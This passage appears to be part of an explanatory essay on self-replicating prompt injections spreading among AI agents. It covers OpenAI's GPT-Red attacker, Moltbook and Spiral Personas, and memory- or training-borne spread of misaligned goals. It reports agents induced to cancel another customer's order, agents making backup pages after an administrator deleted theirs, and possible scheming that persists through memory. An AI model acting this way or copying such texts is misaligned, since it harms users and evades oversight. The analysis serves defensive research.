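The doses on Baym and colleagues' plates stayed roughly constant, but developers keep changing their models. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* described using automated attacks to find and fix weaknesses in its browser agent before anyone exploited them.

OpenAI's later attacker is GPT-Red, the model that found the self-copying injections. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks as the defending models in its training improved. OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to write injections for training GPT-5.6, as it had done with weaker versions for every production model since GPT-5.3.

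GPT-Red is a strong attacker. It succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human testers in the same scenarios. It also successfully attacked nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. After receiving a description and practicing on a simulated agent, it got a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut prices and cancel another customer's order.

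Training against GPT-Red greatly improved resistance to prompt injection. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. It failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Its accuracy was above 97% on several benchmarks that placed injections in developer tools and web pages. OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in unnecessary refusals.

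If a self-replicating prompt succeeded with 0.05% of the agents it reached, each host would have to reach more than 2,000 agents to keep it spreading. But 0.05% is an average over many attacks, and some kinds may work much more often than others. One class of attack that had succeeded at least 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 now succeeds less than 10% of the time. At a rate just under 10%, each host would need to reach only a little over ten agents. Because GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, its results against GPT-Red may overstate how well it resists an unfamiliar attacker.

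Techzine reports that GPT-Red is less effective at attacks that span several conversations and has limited support for injections in images, so OpenAI still uses human testers. The first limitation could matter for self-replicating prompts because each hop usually happens in a separate conversation, though perhaps not much, since a model only has to resist the prompt within one conversation to stop a hop.

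OpenAI's disclosure of self-copying injections involved older models. CBINEWS reports that the email and file examples worked on GPT-5.4-mini and the multi-step example worked on GPT-5.5. OpenAI expects its future models to resist such injections better because they will have encountered them in training, and the gains so far make this plausible. But in 2025, OpenAI called resistance to such attacks in general a "hard, open problem".

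Retraining raises the barrier over time, whereas the plate raised it from one place to the next. Baym and colleagues point out that bacteria on the plate were under no time limit, so a population could stay at a boundary until the right mutant appeared. If the dose rises everywhere at once, bacteria have to adapt before it becomes too high or die out. A new model imposes such a time limit only where it replaces the old one. A text can keep circulating and varying among agents that run an older, less resistant model, so retiring old models would also help to protect agents that run newer ones.

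At one hop an hour, a text would pass through about 2,900 hops in the four months between the two models that OpenAI compared, which is ample time for simple changes to accumulate if the text keeps spreading. However, developers can add or revise a warning much sooner, without waiting for a new model.

### Whether larger networks change the balance

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are a real but limited threat at present. Breeding one for a particular purpose is fairly expensive and may fail, and the result may not work on other models. Training models to resist other attempts to make them misbehave also helps protect them against harmful mind viruses. Self-replication often gives an attacker little advantage. For example, when several agents share a machine, an attacker can usually gain access to it by compromising just one agent.

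The researchers expect that last reason to weaken as companies use more specialised agents. An agent with important permissions might then be reachable only through several others. Networks that connect many smaller groups of agents would also give a text more places to persist. Once a text had infected a large share of the agents, operators would have to reset most of them at once, or those still infected could reinfect the rest. Protecting the agents with something like the warning would avoid this.

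If each host had more contacts, the warning would also have to reach a larger share of agents to stop the spread. With 100 contacts per host, and half of the unwarned ones becoming infected, that share would be more than 98%, compared with 60% when each host met five agents. A network of that size would produce far more variants than the 150 texts in the breeding experiment.

The balance also depends on whether agents improve faster at persuading each other or at resisting persuasion. Papadopoulos and colleagues consider this a crucial question for future research. In their tests, the more capable models were generally harder to infect, but GPT-5.4 was a clear exception.

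## What has been seen among deployed agents and their users

In all of these experiments, researchers chose the starting text and decided which agents would meet. The evidence about what happens without that control comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, and from a group of online communities whose members carried texts from one chatbot to another in 2025. Similar texts appeared in large numbers in both, but it is hard to tell whether they descended from one another or arose separately.

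### Moltbook and its population

Moltbook works like Reddit, except that agents write the posts and comments and cast the votes. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, the platform that Zhang and colleagues attacked in *AgentWorm*. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within three days and that by 31 January they were publishing nearly 43,000 posts a day. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) later reported over two million registered agents. In some posts, agents claimed to be conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism or declared humanity obsolete, and screenshots of these posts spread widely on other social networks.

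These totals are a poor measure of how many independent hosts a text could reach. According to Li, the security company Wiz found Moltbook's database unprotected and learned that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents the site then claimed, an average of 88 each. Anyone with the right key could also post as any agent. Other researchers cited by Li found that over 93% of comments received no reply and that about a third of all messages duplicated a few popular templates. A single person running many agents could have produced much of this repeated text.

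### A search for mind viruses

Papadopoulos and colleagues searched a collection of 1.4 million Moltbook posts, ending on 18 March 2026, for texts that had spread from agent to agent. They first discarded about half of the posts, which mentioned a token that spammers had promoted heavily. Of the rest, about 35,000 contained phrases typical of prompt injections or of requests to share a message or change an agent's instructions. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to classify which of these were attempts to spread something like a mind virus. This left about 2,000 posts by some 400 authors, or roughly 0.3% of the posts that remained after the first step.

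The researchers looked for possible descendants of these posts by searching for shared links or unusual names, for shared sequences of ten words, and for similar embeddings. All three methods found essentially the same clusters. In each cluster, one agent or a few agents had written most or all of the posts, although the clusters at first looked like successful mind viruses.

The most prominent cluster came from an invitation to post in a particular Moltbook community and to repeat the invitation in every later post. Seven accounts, probably run by one person, posted at the same regular rate and produced the great majority of the posts. Some other agents did what the invitation asked, so it made a first hop, but they stopped soon after the seven accounts did.

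That silence is good evidence against sustained spread. Suppose 100 agents had taken up the invitation by the time the seven accounts stopped. If each agent, including the new recruits, had gone on to recruit an average of 0.5 others, about 100 more would have joined before the invitation died out. With an average of 0.05, only about five more would have joined. The quick end suggests an average much closer to 0.05, far below the one new agent per agent that a text needs to keep spreading.

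Crustafarianism was the only partial exception. One agent wrote most of the posts about it, but others kept posting for a while after that agent slowed down. Some may have done so because their owners had read about the religion, which was also popular among people. The religion had an installation command that overwrote an agent's own files, but agents other than the main one wrote fewer than ten posts containing it.

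The search started from explicit phrases, so it would have missed subtler texts. It covered public posts but not the files where agents keep their instructions, and the researchers could not see which posts an agent had read before writing its own. They call the analysis rough. It is better evidence that no text spread very widely than that none passed through two or three agents.

Papadopoulos and colleagues failed to spread a text by posts alone on a private copy of Moltbook, which supports the same conclusion. They think the copy was an easier setting overall than the real site. They placed the text in the latest post, so each new agent was sure to come across it, and no other agents posted during the session. However, they moved the site's clock forward two hours before an infected agent could post, and the agent often recognised the same few names it had seen before, so it might have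 seen little point in repeating the message.

### How much people steered the agents

Li tried to separate agents acting on their own from agents that people were directing. An OpenClaw agent normally wakes at a fixed interval of four hours or more to check the site, so its posts should be fairly regular. A person can prompt an agent at any time. Li therefore calculated, for each author,

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the intervals between posts / mean interval

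For example, intervals of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give about 0.18, while intervals of 0.5, 0.5, 2 and 13 hours have the same mean but give about 1.3. Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and values above 1.0 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 authors with at least five posts, 15.3% were below 0.5 and 54.8% were above 1.0.

Li used a 44-hour shutdown of Moltbook as a test. The shutdown reset every agent's login, so someone had to reconnect each agent by hand, and Li expected closely supervised agents to return first. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li also traced six of the most famous developments on the site, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

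Timing is an imperfect guide to who wrote a post. One long gap can make a regular agent look irregular. If an agent posts every four hours but goes silent for 44 hours once in twenty intervals, its coefficient rises to about 1.5 unless the gap is left out. A person who schedules posts can also look like an agent. The seven accounts behind the invitation posted very regularly, but probably because one person ran them. Li found no significant association between timing and promotional or similar content, and notes that an operator may have an agent post promotions on a regular schedule.

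Human involvement does not by itself rule out evolution, since people also copied and altered chain letters. But if people wrote a text and posted it through hundreds of accounts, its popularity is evidence of their effort, not of copying by agents. Li found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments on Moltbook, often within a second of each other. After the site intervened, their share fell to 0.5%.

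Conversations among the agents also drifted quickly from their opening posts. Li estimated that the characteristics of an opening post faded by half every 0.58 replies in threads started by people and every 0.72 replies in threads started by autonomous agents. At those rates, about 9% and 15% would remain after two replies. A text that spread only through ordinary conversation would therefore have had very little time to be passed on. These figures do not measure copy fidelity, because a reply is not meant to be a copy.

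Successful posts could also have influenced later ones without any agent copying them. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites research in which agents shifted their content towards patterns that received upvotes. This resembles selection, because popular patterns become more common. But an agent that adjusts its style in response to upvotes is learning, and its new posts need not descend from the popular ones.

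Messages can also persist because agents plan for it, without any selection among variants. In 2026, OpenAI's agents used a German programming wiki as a message board. When an administrator began deleting their pages, the agents made backup pages, according to *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (GeekPark, 2026), which recounts a Reuters report. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its agents used the wiki to coordinate.

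### Personas that users carried between chatbots

On Moltbook, agents could read each other's posts directly. In the cases Lopez (2025) describes in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, people passed most of the text along. Lopez set out to study people who had developed psychosis after long conversations with chatbots, and found a broader pattern in which users reported that their chatbot had "awakened" as a distinct persona. They then posted manifestos and poems on its behalf, and often started projects to help other personas emerge. Lopez calls them Spiral Personas because so many of them wrote about spirals, along with recursion and consciousness.

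Users published two kinds of text that could spread a persona. A seed is a short prompt designed to bring out a similar persona in another chatbot. A spore is a longer collection of information about one persona, meant to restore it in a new conversation or on another company's model. Users also pasted messages back and forth so that two personas could talk. The personas' messages often began and ended with elaborate formulas, which Lopez thinks were partly meant to show the user which part to copy.

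Lopez collected the cases by hand from hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. The collection is evidence that the pattern existed and that users passed such texts around, but it cannot establish how common the pattern was or how much of it came from copying, because Lopez was looking for accounts of this kind and could see only what their owners published. Lopez put the number of daily ChatGPT users at 190 million. If one in 100,000 of them had independently drawn out such a persona, there would have been 1,900 cases without any transmission.

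There is some direct evidence that seeds can produce personas. In the few full transcripts Lopez found, the user had often begun with a seed from elsewhere. Lopez also tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half the time they produced a persona of the expected kind. But a seed describes the persona it is meant to bring out, so this shows only that a model will follow the description, not that the new persona would distribute the same seed, as a self-replicating prompt must.

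The timing suggests that the model mattered more than the texts. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the beginning of April, soon after OpenAI updated ChatGPT 4o on 27 March. Activity fell in August, when OpenAI temporarily retired that model. An update reaches all users at once and could produce many separate cases within days, whereas a text spreading from a few people would normally take longer to reach many others. Lopez also found that nearly all cases involved ChatGPT, usually 4o.

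The cases on other models are better evidence of transmission. In almost all of those Lopez found, the user had used ChatGPT first, and the persona had often suggested switching models. Users could therefore have brought a persona to a model that would rarely have produced it unprompted. But the users' own interests could also explain these cases, since a person who wanted an awakened chatbot on one service would probably have encouraged one on the next.

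Some personas wrote in rows of emojis and alchemical symbols. To test how much meaning these messages preserved, Lopez also asked several models to translate an example without any context. Most translations mentioned similar subjects, such as the mind's freedom from restriction, but differed greatly in detail, and one model did not identify any message. Lopez judged the fidelity to be poor. Pasting the symbols would preserve them exactly, but a model that restated them would probably keep only the broad themes.

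Readers disagreed about what a theory of this spread would need. One objected that Lopez described the texts closely but said little about why people passed them on. If users believed they were helping a conscious being, that belief would explain their behaviour, and predicting which texts would spread would require studying it. Another replied that the process could be studied without settling whether the claims were true. Both can be right, since selection depends on which features of a text lead people to pass it on. *Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, similarly says that the talk of parasites has been mostly descriptive so far and asks what predictions follow from it.

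### When likeness is not evidence of descent

Consciousness, continuity and memory are recurring themes in Spiral Personas, Moltbook posts and the texts bred by Papadopoulos and colleagues. The same themes also appear when models have no such text to copy, so the similarity alone doesn't show that these texts are one family that spread from place to place.

Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 tended to drift into talk of consciousness and spiritual bliss when left to talk to themselves. Lopez regards this as an instance of the same phenomenon. The six agents that wrote the posts on Papadopoulos and colleagues' private copy of Moltbook also drifted towards digital souls and consciousness. In one later test, an agent read a simple request to welcome newcomers and wrote a new post that turned it into a long reflection on identity and consciousness, neither of which the request had mentioned.

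The researchers then tested whether breeding had made the themes common in their mind viruses. They asked Kimi K2.5, the model that had written most of the variations, to write new texts for the same causes and actions without breeding. They used two versions of the request. One was from the breeding program, and the other left out language that might encourage the themes, such as mentions of agents losing their memory. Claude judged which themes each text contained. The table gives the percentage of texts with each theme.

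| Theme | New texts, neutral request | New texts, original request | Bred texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resonance, echoes and frequencies | 23 | 29 | 22 |
| Protocols | 99 | 85 | 93 |
| Consciousness and persistence | 53 | 96 | 99 |
| Invented technical language | 75 | 36 | 45 |
| Agents as "nodes" to be aligned | 85 | 86 | 79 |
| A coming convergence | 45 | 50 | 14 |

If breeding had made the themes common, they should be much more frequent in the bred texts than in new texts written for the same request. For five of the six themes, the frequencies differed by less than ten percentage points. The sixth, convergence, was much rarer in the bred texts. Removing the suggestive language from the request cut the share of texts about consciousness and persistence from 96% to 53%.

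This points to mutation bias. Kimi K2.5 tended to write in this style whenever someone asked it for a text that spreads, whether or not the style helped the text spread. The comparison suggests that most of the style was there before selection began, although GeekPark told its readers that natural selection had produced it. Four other models also used the themes often, to varying degrees. The exception was Llama 3.3, which mentioned consciousness or persistence in only 1% of its texts.

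A shared bias makes common themes nearly useless as evidence of descent. If 99% of a model's texts mention protocols, two unrelated texts will both mention them about 98% of the time. An odd detail that the model produces once in a thousand texts will appear in both texts in only one of a million unrelated pairs. The woman's car and the 51 days in the chain letters were odd details of this kind.

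For Spiral Personas, the equivalent would be an error or an arbitrary name that appears in one seed and then in later seeds from users who had seen it. Alchemical symbols look arbitrary, and Lopez considers them a good sign of such a persona, but a model might tend to use them without being given a seed. Gurkan and colleagues' chains show that models can return to the same few forms even when told to make changes. A researcher could test this for the symbols by asking the same model for similar texts many times, in new conversations without a seed, and counting how often the symbols appear.

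Some users were upset to find that other people's chatbots had produced "their" ideas, and suspected theft. Lopez took these reactions as evidence that the main themes had usually arisen independently. The personas also often used the word "ache", apparently to refer to the lack of continuity between conversations. Lopez left open whether this usage had spread between personas or had arisen many times.

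### Whether the themes help a text spread

A theme that comes from mutation bias can still help a text spread. To test this, Papadopoulos and colleagues had a model rewrite their mind viruses without the themes. In the coding project, the rewritten texts spread considerably less well than the originals, especially the harmful ones. Rewriting alone can damage a text, so the researchers also made versions that kept the themes and concentrated on two of them. These also spread less well than the originals, but the loss was typically smaller. The themes therefore seem to account for part of the loss in the versions without them.

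In the virus chain, removing the themes usually weakened texts about beliefs, again mainly the harmful ones, but the text about American dominance did better without them. The researchers also bred new texts while forbidding the themes, and some of these spread well. Texts requesting an action did about as well without the themes on average, but individual results varied widely. One text spread far less on Gemini 3 Flash, and another spread much better on Claude Haiku 4.5.

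The researchers then looked for a cause inside two other models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 32B. They recorded each model's internal activity while it responded under themed instructions and under plain instructions with the same belief and goal. The average difference between the two gave them a direction in that activity that they could strengthen artificially. They gave an agent a passion, such as a love of books, and a single tool for messaging other agents, and asked what it wanted to do. As they strengthened the direction, both models chose to send a message substantially more often, until Gemma's answers became incoherent.

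This suggests that models associate the themes with spreading ideas, so the themes themselves encourage an agent to contact others. The researchers point out that this evidence would be weaker if the themed instructions also asked agents more strongly to spread the idea, because the direction would then contain that request as well as the style. They also suggest that the themes may make harmful ideas more acceptable to an agent, which would explain why harmful texts lost more without them.

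The themes help texts get copied somewhat but are not necessary. Even if the advantage is real, selection would have little effect where nearly every text already has the theme. It would matter more in a mixed population, such as one where some agents ran Llama 3.3 and wrote plainer texts.

### Values that spread through memory

The texts discussed so far were public or passed openly between agents. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (Mallen, 2025), a post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers a less visible route, an AI system's own long-term memory. The concern is that a system might start out with acceptable goals, or scheme only occasionally, where scheming means secretly working towards goals its developers did not intend. Updates to its memory could then make it scheme consistently.

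Memory can make a rare failure permanent. Suppose a system adopts a harmful goal in one conversation out of 1,000. Without memory, the goal disappears when the conversation ends. If the system saves the goal to memory, it may read that note at the start of every later conversation, and copies that share the memory may read it too. Notes that lead the system to keep or repeat them would then last longer than other notes. This could meet all three of Godfrey-Smith's conditions, with notes in place of prompts.

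One objection is that developers' training already selects strongly among a model's tendencies. If training has not produced a harmful long-term goal, the weaker selection among written notes may be unlikely to produce one either. The objection is weaker if a developer works hard to remove such goals during training but ignores what the system later writes in its memory. Mallen thinks some countermeasures would take fairly few resources.

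The closest experimental evidence is the virus chain, in which only the agents' files carried ideas from one meeting to the next. But the researchers supplied those ideas, and Mallen's concern includes goals that arise during use. Neither Lopez's cases nor the Moltbook search shows a harmful goal arising and spreading in this way.

### Text that enters later models' training data

Published text can reach a model through training, even if no agent ever looks it up. Developers train new models partly on text from the internet, which now includes a great deal written by earlier models. A model influenced by a text in its training data could therefore produce more text like it, which later models could learn from in turn. Papadopoulos and colleagues name this loop as a subject for future research and suggest that it might produce mind viruses that nobody designed.

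Lopez reports that many of the manifestos posted for Spiral Personas were explicitly meant to get their ideas into the training data of later models. Lopez recommends that developers leave this material out, but offers no evidence that such material has changed a model.

The mechanism is plausible. Hintze's tiny models passed on their genomes through training, and research on subliminal learning shows that a model can acquire tendencies from data another model has generated. But in Hintze's experiment the genome made up all or much of the training data, whereas any one text is a tiny part of a large model's training data. If the 1.4 million Moltbook posts averaged 200 tokens each, they would total 280 million tokens, or about one token in 54,000 of a 15-trillion-token training set. Mind viruses were only a small fraction of those posts. Models can learn distinctive passages that appear rarely,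 so an effect is still possible, but the small share makes it harder to assume one.

The differences between models are weak evidence that some models learned the themes from the wave of Spiral Personas. Meta released Llama 3.3, the only model in the comparison that mostly lacked the themes, in December 2024, before the wave. Most of the others came out after it. However, Llama 3.3 is only one model, and it also differs from the others in its developer and training. ChatGPT 4o produced the personas before their manifestos existed, so the manifestos could at most have strengthened an existing tendency.

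A convincing test would train two otherwise identical models, one with the texts and one without, and count how often each produced similar texts unprompted. The comparison is needed because a model biased toward such texts would write some even without training on them. To show inheritance, researchers would also have to make a distinctive change to the training texts and find that change in the model's output. Showing selection would require several generations of models and competing versions of the text.

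This route would also be slow. If a developer trained a new model on recent web text once a year, a text would pass through only ten generations in a decade, and developers would choose what to include each time. Published pages often stay online for years, so a text could appear in the training data of several models without any of them having copied it. Its continued presence would then be evidence only that the page had stayed online. To show that the text was reproducing, the number of copies would have to rise by more than the models would have written anyway.
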